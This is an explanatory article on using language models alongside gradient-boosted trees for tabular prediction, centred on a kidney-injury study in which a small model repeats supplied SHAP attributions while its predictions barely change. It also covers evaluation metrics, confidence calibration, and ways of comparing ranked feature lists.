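# When a Language Model Repeats Another Model's Reasons: Feature-Attention Alignment and Changed Predictions

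## Predictions from tables and the features behind them

Hospitals, banks and insurers keep much of their data about people in tables. Each row is a person, such as a patient or a loan applicant. One column holds the outcome to be predicted, and the others hold features such as age or income. The usual tool is a *structured model*, which is trained directly on the table. More recently, researchers have also tried large language models, writing a row out as text and asking for the outcome in a prompt. The two can be used in sequence. The structured model makes a prediction, software computes which features drove it, and those features go into the language model's prompt along with the record. The language model will then often give the same features as its own reasons, but Dasula, Desikan and Srivastava (2026) found in *LLM Doesn't Know What It Doesn't Know*, a study of kidney injury, that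 its prediction may hardly change. They named this pattern *shallow adoption*.

### A patient record as text

Turning a table row into text is called serialisation. *Accept or Deny?* (2025), a study of loan approval, presents one applicant in six formats, including a bulleted list, LaTeX code and plain sentences. The TabLLM study (2023) compared nine formats, and according to *Semantic insurance pricing with large language models* (2026), the plain sentence template "The [feature name] is [value]" consistently beat more elaborate ones, including prose written by GPT-3, which contained invented details.

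The kidney study concerned acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, and its records gave laboratory values as low, normal, high or unknown. Here is an invented patient in that style, with only five features, inside a prompt that requests the same things Dasula and colleagues requested:

> Predict whether this patient will develop acute kidney injury.
>
> The age is 74. The blood urea nitrogen is high. The patient has heart failure. The sodium is normal. The systolic blood pressure is normal.
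>
> Reply in JSON with a label (1 = injury, 0 = no injury), a confidence between 0 and 1, and the five features that mattered most, in order, each marked as raising or lowering the risk.

This is *zero-shot* prompting, because the prompt contains no case with a known outcome. All the model has to go on is whatever its training text contained about urea, age and kidneys. In *few-shot* prompting a handful of labelled records come before the patient in question:

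> The age is 45. The blood urea nitrogen is normal. The patient does not have heart failure. The sodium is normal. The systolic blood pressure is high. Label: 0.

Dasula and colleagues used four such examples, two for each outcome. The examples add text to the model's prompt without changing its parameters. Each example gives an outcome but does not state which feature mattered.

Changing only the format of a prompt can change a language model's predictions. *LLM4CKD* (Kabir and Munira, 2026) tested five language models on the records of 284 adults in Bangladesh, some with early chronic kidney disease. Mistral-7B, a small open model, received the same list of selected features in an instruction prompt and in a chat prompt. Its balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on sick and healthy people) was 0.77 with the instruction prompt and 0.50, the level of guessing, with the chat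 prompt. A changed prediction alone is therefore weak evidence that a language model has used new reasons.

### Gradient-boosted trees

The structured models in this field are mostly gradient-boosted trees. A decision tree splits patients on one feature at a time (urea high or not, age over 70 or not) until each patient lands in a small group, and it assigns each group a number. One small tree predicts poorly, so boosting builds many in sequence. The first tree gives each patient a rough score, and the algorithm fits each later tree to the remaining errors. The final score is the sum over all the trees, which the logistic function turns into a probability. XGBoost and LightGBM are two widely used programs for building these models. In *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*, a study of loan defaults, AlMarri, Marti and colleagues (2025) let LightGBM build up to 10,000 trees, multiplied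 each tree's contribution by 0.01, and stopped early if 100 more trees brought no improvement on validation data. Such a model learns only from the values in the table, so renaming the "urea" column "column 17" would not change its predictions.

### SHAP values

Nobody can read thousands of trees, and so people summarise them with *feature attributions*: numbers saying how much, and in which direction, one feature contributed to one prediction. The SHAP value is the most familiar kind. It rests on an idea from cooperative game theory, the Shapley value, which divides a payoff among players who earned it together. Here the players are features and the payoff is the model's output. For feature $i$,

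$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S)\bigr]$$

where $F$ is the set of all features, $S$ is any group of features that leaves out $i$, and $f(S)$ is the model's output when only the features in $S$ are known. (A tree model cannot run with half its columns missing, so in practice one averages over values that the unknown features take in other patients.) The bracket is the change that feature $i$ makes when it joins the group $S$. The fraction in front is the share of all possible orderings in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. A SHAP value is thus the average change a feature makes on arrival, taken over every order in which the features could arrive.

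Suppose, for example, that a model uses two features, urea and heart failure. Its score is −0.4 when neither is known, 0.2 with urea alone, 0.0 with heart failure alone and 1.0 with both. Urea raises the score by 0.6 if it is added first and by 1.0 if it is added second, for an average of 0.8. Heart failure raises it by 0.4 if added first and by 0.8 if added second, for an average of 0.6. The two averages sum to 1.4, which is the full change in score from −0.4 to 1.0.

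That is no accident. As Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, write it, $f(x)=\phi_0+\sum_i\phi_i$: the output equals a base value, which is the model's average output, plus all the contributions. For tree models an algorithm called TreeSHAP computes the contributions exactly. A model with just the five features of the invented patient might give this:

| Item | Contribution to the score |
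|---|---|
| Base value | −0.40 |
| Blood urea nitrogen: high | +0.90 |
| Heart failure: yes | +0.50 |
| Age: 74 | +0.30 |
| Systolic blood pressure: normal | −0.25 |
| Sodium: normal | −0.15 |
| **Total score** | **+0.90** |

The five contributions sum to 1.30, and adding the base value gives a score of 0.90. The score is in log-odds, the scale on which boosted trees usually add up their results. The logistic function converts it to a probability of $1/(1+e^{-0.9})$, or about 0.71. This is above one half, so the predicted label is 1, injury.

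Anyone with the whole table can add up the contributions and get the model's prediction without seeing the patient. Dasula and colleagues supplied only the five largest contributions from a model with fifty features, so the sum is incomplete, but five positive contributions would still strongly suggest what the model predicted.

A SHAP value also describes a model, and the model may have learned an odd relationship. In the loan data of AlMarri and colleagues, higher interest rates pushed LightGBM towards predicting full repayment but pushed all three language models in the study away from it. An attribution can therefore describe the structured model correctly and still contradict what a language model, or a banker, would expect.

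### Three meanings of attention to a feature

It is easy to say that a language model "attends to" urea, and the phrase can refer to three different things.

*Attention weights* are numbers inside a transformer, the design behind current language models. When a transformer processes a word, it takes weighted averages of information from other words in the text, and the weights determine how much each contributes. A large weight on "urea" may suggest that urea mattered, but few people now accept the weights as explanations without other evidence. Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, call explanations of this kind simple but often unreliable, and point to a dispute that began in 2019, when Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace showed that one could often replace a text classifier's attention weights with very different ones and get practically the same prediction.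 That makes it hard to regard the original weights as the reason for the prediction. Sofia Serrano and Noah Smith found the weights to be only a noisy guide to what the output depended on. Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter objected that a trained model would not arrive at weights altered by hand, case by case, and that whether the weights explain a prediction depends on what one wants from an explanation.

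*Stated importance* is the ranking of features that the language model writes when a prompt asks for one, like the top five features above. The model generates this ranking the same way it generates any other text, and the ranking may or may not match the features behind the accompanying prediction. Admoni and colleagues observe that the features driving an answer often differ from those emphasised in its explanation.

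*Actual influence* is how much the model's own output changes when someone removes or alters a feature. The simplest test is to delete the sentence about urea, run the prompt again and compare the outputs. Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025), in *llmSHAP*, write this difference as $h(X)-h(X\setminus\{x\})$, the output on the full record minus the output without feature $x$. The test can be inaccurate when features work together. In the two-feature example above, deleting urea lowers the score by 1.0 and deleting heart failure lowers it by 0.8. These sum to 1.8, although the two features together contribute only 1.4, because each deletion also removes the part of the score that needs both. Shapley values correct this but require many model calls. AlMarri and colleagues, who estimated them for language models, needed about 440 calls for each loan. Language models also normally pick their words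 partly at random, so the same record can produce different outputs. Naudot and colleagues prove that the contributions are then not guaranteed to add up, unless one stores the first result for each group of features and reuses it.

*Feature-attention alignment* uses only the second of these meanings. It is how closely a language model's stated feature importance matches the structured model's attributions, and it does not involve attention weights. Alignment could be perfect even if the features had no actual influence.

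### Accuracy, F1 and AUROC

Suppose a model labels 100 patients, half of whom go on to have a kidney injury.

| | Predicted injury | Predicted no injury |
|---|---|---|
| Injury | 30 | 20 |
| No injury | 10 | 40 |

*Accuracy* is the share of correct labels, here 70 out of 100, or 0.70. *F1* measures only how well the model finds injuries, and is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Of the 40 patients the model flagged, 30 had an injury, so precision is 0.75. Of the 50 injuries, the model found 30, so recall is 0.60. F1 is then $2\times0.75\times0.60/(0.75+0.60)$, or about 0.67.

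Accuracy and F1 can differ widely. In *Evaluating Pretrained Language Semantics for Structured EHR Prediction Tasks*, Gupta, Delaney and Russo (2026) predicted deaths in hospital, using test data in which 2.8% of admissions ended in death. A program that always answered "survives" would have an accuracy of 0.97 and an F1 of zero. Their XGBoost model had a slightly lower accuracy, 0.964, but an F1 of 0.31. Accuracy can also mislead when classes are balanced, though less obviously. The zero-shot model of Dasula and colleagues had an accuracy of 0.49, close to that of random guessing, but an F1 of zero because it did not detect a single injury.

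*AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, requires a score for each patient, not just a label. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the outcome has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If two injured patients score 0.9 and 0.4, and two uninjured patients score 0.6 and 0.2, the injured patient has the higher score in three of the four possible pairs, and the AUROC is 0.75. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so if a model's scores all rise or fall without changing order, many of its labels can change while its AUROC stays the same.

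Researchers can get a score from a language model in more than one way. Gupta and colleagues used the probabilities that the model assigned to the answers "0" and "1", whereas AlMarri and colleagues had the model write a probability in its reply.

### Why both kinds of model are in use

Dasula and colleagues report that clinics increasingly run language models alongside structured models, often without careful evaluation. Part of the appeal is that language models can explain predictions in readable prose. Lukassen and colleagues point out that most doctors, managers and regulators lack the statistical training to interpret SHAP output, and several systems now pass that output to a language model to write up. In lending, where regulation makes opaque decisions risky, AlMarri and colleagues ran both kinds of model on the same loans, partly to see whether combining them would improve predictions.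 The combination did worse than LightGBM alone, with an AUROC of 0.70 against 0.73. A more ambitious use is to put the structured model's attributions in the prompt, as *supplied attributions*, in the hope that the language model will combine them with its medical or financial knowledge and make better predictions.

A language model's predictions from tables have room to improve. On the four hospital tasks of Gupta and colleagues, published in November 2026, Mistral-7B without examples had AUROCs between 0.53 and 0.63, and XGBoost between 0.71 and 0.87. After they trained Mistral on the hospital's own records, it beat XGBoost on every task, although their XGBoost was probably not at its best because it received only counts of medical codes, without the measured values. Garnelo and Czarnecki (2026), in *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*, tested prompting alone by giving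 Claude Opus 4.6, a frontier model from early 2026, whole training tables in a single prompt. They allowed it no tools, because an agent that could write code might have fitted a boosted tree. Claude was the only one of nine methods whose accuracy fell as the number of columns grew, and from about sixteen columns on, it did no better on most datasets than always guessing the more common class.

Language models do have an advantage when there are very few labelled cases. In *Do You Even Need More Data?*, Grushina, Kuvshinova and colleagues (2026) found that zero-shot prompting was equivalent to having up to about 16 labelled examples on simpler tables, but had no advantage on complex ones. In Kabir and Munira's tests with four examples, the language model Qwen-3 reached a balanced accuracy of 0.81, compared with 0.66 for TabPFN, a network pretrained on synthetic tables. With 32 examples, TabPFN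 led by 0.82 to 0.76. Each test set had fewer than sixty people, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but the review *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) describes the same narrow and fading advantage across the literature.

Networks such as TabPFN have overtaken boosted trees on standard benchmarks, according to *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), a report by TabPFN's maker, Prior Labs. But the report says that carefully tuned conventional models still lead on very large tables, on predictions about later periods, and on groups absent from the training data, such as the patients of a new hospital.

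## The kidney-injury experiment that named shallow adoption

Dasula and colleagues wanted to know whether a language model can recognise when its own predictions from a table are unreliable. They compared the reasons it gave with those of a structured model for the same patients. In two of their four conditions, they also put the structured model's reasons into the prompt. They saw shallow adoption in one of those two conditions. Their short workshop paper of June 2026 describes it in one paragraph, based on a few numbers.

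### The patients and the structured model

The records come from MIMIC-IV, a public research database from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. It covers adults who came to the emergency department or an intensive care unit between 2008 and 2019, and includes about 431,000 hospital admissions (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset*, 2023).

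Doctors recognise acute kidney injury mainly by a rise in creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys clear from the blood. Dasula and colleagues applied the KDIGO criteria to each patient's creatinine measurements over a moving window, and counted any of the three stages of injury as a positive case. From about 209,000 eligible admissions, they drew 5,000 with an injury and 5,000 without. The accuracies below therefore apply to an artificially balanced sample, since only about one in ten hospital patients has such an injury.

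Each admission had 321 features, including demographics, vital signs, diagnosis codes and laboratory values. Missing laboratory values were deliberately labeled "unknown" to preserve a record of which tests doctors had ordered. A structured model can learn from thousands of cases that a missing test is predictive, but a language model's training text is unlikely to include much about this.

Johnson and colleagues explain that trained staff assign MIMIC-IV's diagnosis codes after reviewing the signed notes from a stay. Dasula and colleagues do not state whether they used only codes from earlier stays. If they also used codes from the current stay, some records contained information that no doctor had at the time. Both models received the same codes, so this would affect the absolute accuracies more than the comparison.

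Dasula and colleagues trained XGBoost on 8,000 of the admissions, and it reached an accuracy of 0.83 on the other 2,000. They then cut the table to its 50 most influential features, so that a record would fit comfortably in a prompt, and found that XGBoost did as well as before. They ran the language model on 300 of the 2,000 test patients, so one percentage point of its accuracy corresponds to three patients.

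### Four prompts for the same 300 patients

The language model was Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, a small open model from 2024 with about 7 billion parameters. For privacy, Dasula and colleagues ran it on their own hardware. Every patient went through four conditions:

- zero-shot, with only the record and the request;
- zero-shot with supplied attributions;
- few-shot, with four labelled patients;
- few-shot with supplied attributions.

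The supplied attributions were the five features with the largest SHAP values for that particular patient, each with its importance score and its direction. For the invented patient of the previous section, the addition to the prompt might have read:

> Another model found these features most important for this patient: high blood urea nitrogen (0.90), heart failure (0.50) and age 74 (0.30), which raise risk, and normal systolic blood pressure (0.25) and normal sodium (0.15), which lower it.

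In all four conditions, Qwen had to reply with a label, a confidence and five ranked features with their directions. The supplied list had nearly the same form as the requested one, so copying it required no medical knowledge.

Dasula and colleagues enforced the reply format with *Jsonformer*, a program that fills in the brackets and field names and lets the language model generate only the values. This guarantees a readable reply, but it also prevents the model from reasoning in text before it generates a label. If the fields came in the order the paper lists them, Qwen produced the label before it began the ranking.

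Dasula and colleagues do not report whether the four worked examples in the fourth condition came with attributions of their own. If they did, Qwen could see how a list of risk-raising features relates to the label 1, which neither the examples nor the attributions would have shown alone.

### The results

| | XGBoost | Zero-shot | Zero-shot + attributions | Few-shot | Few-shot + attributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
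| Accuracy | 0.823 | 0.490 | 0.520 | 0.683 | 0.753 |
| F1 | 0.795 | 0.000 | 0.133 | 0.596 | 0.722 |
| AUROC | 0.851 | 0.500 | 0.529 | 0.688 | 0.756 |
| Feature overlap | – | 0.145 | 0.658 | 0.204 | 0.741 |
| Same top feature | – | 0.023 | 0.377 | 0.010 | 0.820 |
| Direction agreement | – | 0.600 | 0.999 | 0.441 | 1.000 |
| Stated confidence | – | 0.856 | 0.856 | 0.937 | 0.939 |

Feature overlap is the number of features on both models' top-five lists divided by the number on at least one of them. Lists that share one feature score 0.11, and lists that share four score 0.67. Direction agreement covers only the shared features, so in the zero-shot condition it is based on about one feature per patient.

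On its own, Qwen found no injuries, and its reasons overlapped little with XGBoost's. *Standalone LLM and a Pre-specified Agentic Pipeline for Explaining ICU Mortality Predictions* (2026) reports similarly low overlap. In that study, a language model explained the risk of death for 14 intensive care patients without seeing any attributions, and only half of its explanations mentioned even one of the structured model's top SHAP features.

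When the prompt included the attributions, overlap rose from 0.145 to 0.658, or about four features out of five, and Qwen gave almost every shared feature the same direction as XGBoost. Accuracy rose from 49% to 52%, a net gain of nine correct labels among 300 patients, but we can't tell from this how many labels changed in each direction. F1 rose from zero to 0.133, so Qwen still missed most of the injuries.

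Dasula and colleagues named this pattern shallow adoption, in which the language model "copies the structured model's attributions verbally while barely changing its predictions". For the invented patient, such a reply would give the label 0 with a confidence of 0.86, then list high urea, heart failure and age as the three most important features, all raising the risk. The evidence that the predictions barely changed is the small rise in accuracy.

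Qwen reproduced most of the supplied features and nearly all of their directions, but it put XGBoost's top feature first for only 38% of patients.

The four labelled examples had almost the opposite effect, improving Qwen's predictions without bringing its stated reasons much closer to XGBoost's. Accuracy rose by 19 points, to 68.3%, while overlap rose only from 0.145 to 0.204. But Qwen named the same top feature as XGBoost for 1% of patients instead of 2%, and direction agreement fell from 0.600 to 0.441.

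With examples and attributions together, accuracy reached 75.3%, and the stated reasons matched better than in any other condition. Dasula and colleagues report a total gain of 26 points over zero-shot prompting, with a 95% confidence interval of 20 to 33 points. They give no interval for the three-point gain on which shallow adoption depends.

Each of Qwen's values in the AUROC row is within about one point of the corresponding accuracy, as would be expected if they were computed from yes-or-no labels instead of graded scores. They therefore cannot be used to tell whether the attributions raised Qwen's estimate of the risk without changing its label.

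### The argument for two separate gaps

Dasula and colleagues infer from these results that the language model has two independent deficits, each addressed by a different intervention. Without attributions or labelled examples, the model names the wrong features and detects no injuries. Supplying attributions corrects the features it names, but its predictions remain nearly as bad, so identifying the right features cannot be enough to predict well. Labelled examples improve the predictions but barely change the named features, so the examples must provide something else, which Dasula and colleagues take to be the mapping from features to a label.

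They add that the interventions reinforce each other. Using both lowered their Attribution Disagreement Score, which measures how differently the two models rank features, by 1.158, while the separate reductions add up to only 0.796. They conclude that hospitals using language models this way should supply both examples and attributions.

The argument depends heavily on the assumption that Qwen lists the features it uses. Examples raised F1 from zero to 0.596 but barely changed the list. Qwen may have relied on the same features as before and learned what to conclude from them, as the two-gap account requires. But the examples may instead have changed which features influenced the label, without Qwen's list reflecting the change. In that case, the examples acted on both supposed gaps at once, and the gaps are separate only in Qwen's stated reasons.

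It is also unclear whether the examples taught Qwen a mapping. Its zero-shot failure looks like a strong default towards "no injury". The same model, Qwen 2.5 7B, showed this default in the zero-shot tests of *Rethinking Synthetic Rationale Supervision for Disease Prediction* (2026), where it detected 3.6% of the patients with disease. The newer Qwen3-8B detected none. Including two injured patients among the four examples may simply have made the answer "injury" seem more likely. That alone could not produce 68% accuracy, since random answers would still be right only half the time, but it could if Qwen already had some ability to tell sicker patients from healthier ones. The examples would then have supplied only a suitable threshold, which is much less than a mapping. Repeating the few-shot condition with the four labels shuffled would help to distinguish these explanations, but Dasula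 and colleagues did not try it.

The two interventions reinforce each other more clearly in the model's stated reasons than in its predictions. Attributions alone added 3.0 points of accuracy, examples alone added 19.3, and the combination added 26.3, four points more than the sum of the separate gains. Those four points represent 12 patients, again reported without a confidence interval. Examples alone produced almost three quarters of the combined gain, although Dasula and colleagues write that neither intervention alone is sufficient.

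Finally, label leakage is a risk because the five attributions partly reveal XGBoost's prediction, which was right for 82% of these patients. Qwen's improvement from 68.3% to 75.3% could come from weighing the evidence or from deferring to that prediction. Dasula and colleagues acknowledge the problem but argue that Qwen does not simply copy XGBoost, because the top features matched for only 82% of patients and Qwen remained seven points less accurate. But the match in top features concerns the explanation, and a model that usually but not always followed XGBoost's prediction would also end up somewhat less accurate. The paper does not report the relevant figure, which is how often Qwen's label agreed with XGBoost's in this condition.

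### Agreement between the two models without attributions

Dasula and colleagues do report how the two models' predictions compare in the few-shot condition without attributions. They first divided the patients by XGBoost's confidence.

| XGBoost's confidence | Patients | XGBoost's accuracy | Qwen's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.70 | 35 | 74.3% | 54.3% |
| 0.70–0.85 | 160 | 73.1% | 73.8% |
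| 0.85–1.00 | 105 | 99.0% | 64.8% |

They call this an inverse difficulty effect because Qwen was furthest behind on the patients who were easiest for XGBoost. Their explanation is that XGBoost's confident predictions use statistical patterns specific to the hospital's data, which nobody could learn from medical text, while general medical knowledge is enough for many of the other predictions. They think Qwen adds real value where XGBoost is uncertain.

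That reading fits only the middle row. Where XGBoost was least confident, Qwen was 20 points behind, although this figure is rough because it comes from only 35 patients. In the middle row, the two models tied mainly because they gave the same answers, including the same wrong ones. Qwen got 118 of the 160 patients right and XGBoost 117, but Qwen alone was right about only nine patients in the whole sample, so the models can have disagreed about at most 17 patients in that row. Always choosing the correct model when they disagreed would raise overall accuracy to 85.3%, three points above XGBoost, but the simple rule that Dasula and colleagues tried for choosing between them did no better than XGBoost alone.

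The same counts are relevant to shallow adoption in a way the paper does not discuss. Both models were right about 196 patients and both were wrong about 44. Because there were only two possible labels, they must have agreed on 240 of the 300 patients, or 80%, when chance alone would have produced somewhat more than half. Yet their lists of five reasons typically shared only one or two features. Qwen could therefore agree with most of XGBoost's predictions while giving different reasons, and it could also repeat XGBoost's reasons while rejecting its predictions.

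### A confidence that hardly varied

Qwen's stated confidence depended almost entirely on the prompt. It averaged 0.856 in both zero-shot conditions and about 0.94 in both few-shot conditions. It was nearly the same whether a patient's outcome was easy or hard for XGBoost to predict. Its AUROC for identifying correct few-shot predictions was 0.533, barely better than chance. Dasula and colleagues called this confidence "epistemically vacuous" and trained a separate calibrator to estimate when Qwen would be right.

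The calibration errors confirm that the stated confidence barely changed. Expected calibration error groups predictions by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. If the confidence never changes, there is only one group, and the error is the difference between confidence and accuracy. For zero-shot prompting, that difference is 0.856 minus 0.490, or 0.366, which matches the paper. The few-shot figure also matches, at 0.254. With examples and attributions together, the difference is 0.186, but the paper reports 0.202. The confidence must have varied somewhat in that condition, so Dasula and colleagues overstate slightly when they call it "completely invariant".

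Qwen's average confidence did not change in the zero-shot conditions, which suggests shallow adoption. A model that had given some weight to the supplied evidence might have kept the label "no injury" but become less sure of it. But Qwen's confidence responded to so little that the unchanged average is only weak evidence that the attributions had no effect.

Small models also state high confidence on ordinary questions. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, tested five Qwen 2.5 models, including the one in the kidney study, on factual and mathematical questions. When asked to rate their confidence from 0 to 100, the models gave 90 or higher in 13,121 of 15,000 replies. When they could either answer, with a penalty for mistakes, or pass, they passed on 27% of the questions they had rated 90 or higher.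 *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports that six of seven small models stated at least 95% confidence on more than 87% of questions.

Dasula and colleagues draw the stronger conclusion that the language model cannot distinguish what it knows from what it does not know. Their data do not establish this, because a model's internal state may contain information that its stated confidence leaves out, and nobody has examined Qwen's activations during kidney predictions. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, found such a gap in Gemma 3 4B, another small open model. The AUROC for predicting whether its trivia answers were correct was 0.554 using its stated confidence and 0.805 using a simple classifier that read its internal activations. After Cacioli trained the model to state how consistently it answered each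 question, the AUROC for its stated confidence rose to 0.774, but its answers became somewhat less accurate.

The problem may also be smaller in larger models. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) measured the mean squared error of models' stated confidence on trivia questions, where lower is better. Olmo-3-7B scored 0.272, about the same as the 0.275 for random numbers, but the larger gpt-oss-20b scored 0.120, compared with 0.264 for random numbers.

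### The cold-start reading

Dasula and colleagues interpret their findings as a "cold start problem", a term from recommender systems, which cannot suggest suitable films to a new user until they have some information about that user's taste. On this reading, Qwen already has relevant medical knowledge but cannot apply it to a raw table. It lacks guidance on which features to use, how they lead to an outcome, and how far to trust the result. Examples and attributions help it apply that knowledge, and the structured model that the clinic already uses can provide both the attributions and an outside estimate of reliability. Dasula and colleagues expect the same pattern wherever someone applies a language model to specialised tables.

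The analogy is loose because a recommender system at a cold start lacks information, while Qwen supposedly has the information but cannot use it. The main evidence for this hidden knowledge is that Qwen tied with XGBoost in the middle group of patients, but it had four labelled cases in the prompt. In *Rethinking Synthetic Rationale Supervision for Disease Prediction*, the same Qwen model had a zero-shot AUROC of 0.538, so it ranked sick patients above healthy ones only slightly more often than chance. If the model had much usable knowledge and its threshold was just badly placed, it should have ranked patients better. However, the diseases and records were different, and the kidney study has no graded scores to compare.

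Shallow adoption itself doesn't easily fit this reading. In the second condition, Qwen had the record, the five most important features and the direction of each. It didn't need to work out which features mattered, yet it still nearly always answered "no injury". If the cold-start account is right, Qwen was missing only the last step, from a list of risk factors to a positive label.

### Limits and later work

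Dasula and colleagues describe the study as work in progress. The limits they list include possible leakage and the use of only one language model, one task and 300 patients. The feature rankings are Qwen's own reports, and clinicians had not yet reviewed the results. They also did not try other prompting strategies, such as chain of thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers.

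Chain of thought alone would probably not have helped much in the zero-shot condition. In the disease-prediction study, it raised Qwen 2.5 7B's AUROC only from 0.538 to 0.565 and worsened another measure of the model's ranking. *GLoC-EHR* (2026), which also used MIMIC-IV, found that chain of thought lowered the AUROC of zero-shot language models, including one with 70 billion parameters. Neither experiment gave the models attributions, though, and written reasoning might matter more when the prompt contains evidence to reason about.

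It is hard to guess how far the result extends to other language models, because even the ranking of models varies between datasets. In *TabXLLM* (2025), Qwen 2.5 7B classified 67% of cases correctly on a census income dataset, compared with 75.5% for the far larger Qwen3-235B, but on another dataset the smaller model was more accurate, with 71% against 61%. A more capable model might follow supplied attributions more readily, or it might repeat them more fluently while its predictions change just as little.

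The paper appeared at the workshop on Epistemic Intelligence in Machine Learning (EIML), held with the ICML conference in Seoul. EIML's calls for papers invited unfinished work of four to six pages and allowed authors to publish a fuller version elsewhere. By early December 2026, there seemed to be no fuller version, replication or published reply. The experiment consists of 1,200 short replies from a freely available model, so anyone with access to MIMIC-IV could repeat it cheaply.

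## Agreement in words and how it is measured

Dasula and colleagues compared the two models' top-five lists for each patient to judge how closely Qwen's stated reasons matched XGBoost's. They used four measures, and the most complex one is easy to misread.

### Four ways to compare two lists

Let $A$ be XGBoost's list and $B$ Qwen's. *Jaccard overlap*, called feature overlap in the kidney results, is $|A\cap B|/|A\cup B|$. For lists of five, it can take only six values: 0, 0.11, 0.25, 0.43, 0.67 and 1. *Top-1 match* is the share of patients for whom both lists begin with the same feature. *Direction agreement* is the share of features on both lists that the two models give the same direction. Guessing would give about 0.5, and a patient whose lists share no features contributes no value.

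None of these measures covers the whole order. In *Comparing Top k Lists*, a mathematical study motivated by search engines, Fagin, Kumar and Sivakumar (2003) point out that overlap alone would treat two top-ten lists as very close even if one were the reverse of the other. The *Attribution Disagreement Score* includes order through Kendall's tau, a standard rank correlation. Tau classifies every pair of features as concordant if both lists rank the same feature higher, or discordant if they rank different ones higher. With $P$ concordant pairs, $Q$ discordant pairs and no ties, $\tau=(P-Q)/(P+Q)$. The score is $1-\tau$, so it runs from 0 for identical rankings to 2 for opposite ones.

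Two lists of five rarely contain the same five features, so computing tau requires a rule for features that appear on only one list. Dasula and colleagues pool the features from both lists and give each feature rank $K+1$ in any list it is missing from, which is 6 for lists of five.

Suppose XGBoost's list for the invented patient is urea, heart failure, age, systolic blood pressure and sodium. If Qwen gives the same list in the same order, all ten pairs are concordant, so tau is 1 and the score is 0.

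Suppose the record has more features, and Qwen's list is potassium, diabetes, haemoglobin, heart rate and glucose. The pool then has ten features and 45 pairs. In 25 of these pairs, one feature comes from each list, and the two rankings disagree on the order, so the pairs are discordant. For example, XGBoost ranks urea ahead of potassium because potassium is missing from its list, and Qwen ranks potassium ahead of urea because urea is missing from its list. In each of the other 20 pairs, both features come from one list and tie for sixth place on the other. Dividing by all 45 pairs gives a tau of −25/45, or −0.56, and a score of 1.56.

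The usual formula for data with ties is different:

$$\tau_b=\frac{P-Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+T)(P+Q+U)}}$$

Here $T$ is the number of pairs tied only in the first list and $U$ the number tied only in the second. Both are 10 in this example, so tau is −25/35, or −0.71, and the score is 1.71. SciPy, a widely used Python library for scientific computing, applies this correction by default. Dasula and colleagues do not say which version they used. These are the tie-corrected scores for some other pairs of lists:

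| Two lists of five | Overlap | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Same features, same order | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Same features, reverse order | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| Same first four, different fifth | 0.67 | 0.13 |
| One shared feature, first on both | 0.11 | 1.27 |
| One shared feature, third on both | 0.11 | 1.53 |
| One shared feature, fifth on both | 0.11 | 1.80 |
| No shared features | 0.00 | 1.71 |

Oddly, two lists that share only their last feature score worse than two lists that share nothing. XGBoost ranks its other four features above the shared one, while Qwen leaves those four out and so ranks the shared one above them. The same happens in reverse with Qwen's other four, so the shared feature adds eight discordant pairs.

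### A score of 1.54 without attributions

Qwen's zero-shot score was 1.536, and missing overlap accounts for nearly all of it. Qwen shared only about one feature per patient with XGBoost. Lists with no features in common score 1.71, and lists that share one feature in the middle score 1.53. So although a tau of zero gives a score of 1, Qwen's higher score need not mean that the two models ranked features in roughly opposite orders.

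Two lists drawn at random from the 50 features in the prompt would have an average overlap of 0.06 and an average score of about 1.62, not 1, so Qwen was slightly closer to XGBoost than chance. The few-shot score of 1.395 also came with a low overlap of 0.204. *An information measure for comparing top k lists* (2013) notes that distances of this type are sensitive to how many items appear on only one list.

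### Whether Qwen copied the list

According to Dasula and colleagues, Qwen "copies" the attributions in its prompt. If the prompt listed them from most to least important, which the paper does not state, a model that copied them verbatim would have an overlap of 1, a top-1 match of 1 and a score of 0. With attributions but no examples, Qwen's overlap was 0.658, its top-1 match 0.377 and its score 0.881.

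If Qwen had replaced only the last feature on each list, its overlap would have been about the same, 0.67, but its score would have been 0.13. Its actual score is close to what shuffling would produce. The same five features in random order score 1.0 on average, and four shared features in random positions score 1.07. Qwen therefore kept little of the supplied order, but it did keep some. It put XGBoost's top feature first for almost two in five patients, while shuffling would do so for at most one in five. The averages don't show whether Qwen reordered most of the lists or copied some exactly and scrambled the rest.

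Other language models can reproduce a ranking almost perfectly. In *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools in Credit Risk*, Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4-turbo, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash ranked lists of 24 features for 500 loans. Each model received two rankings per loan, one from a logistic regression and one from XGBoost, for a total of 3,000 replies. In one reply, Claude changed "Past 2 Years" to "Past 2 Months" in a feature's name. In all the others, overlap and tau were exactly 1. But the researchers had told the models to copy the order exactly and not to reorder anything based on credit knowledge, and they did not ask for a prediction. The result shows that these models can copy a list, but not whether they would accept one as their own reasons. Geng and colleagues suggest supplying shuffled rankings together with the borrower's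 data to see whether a model follows the list or overrides it, but they did not run that test.

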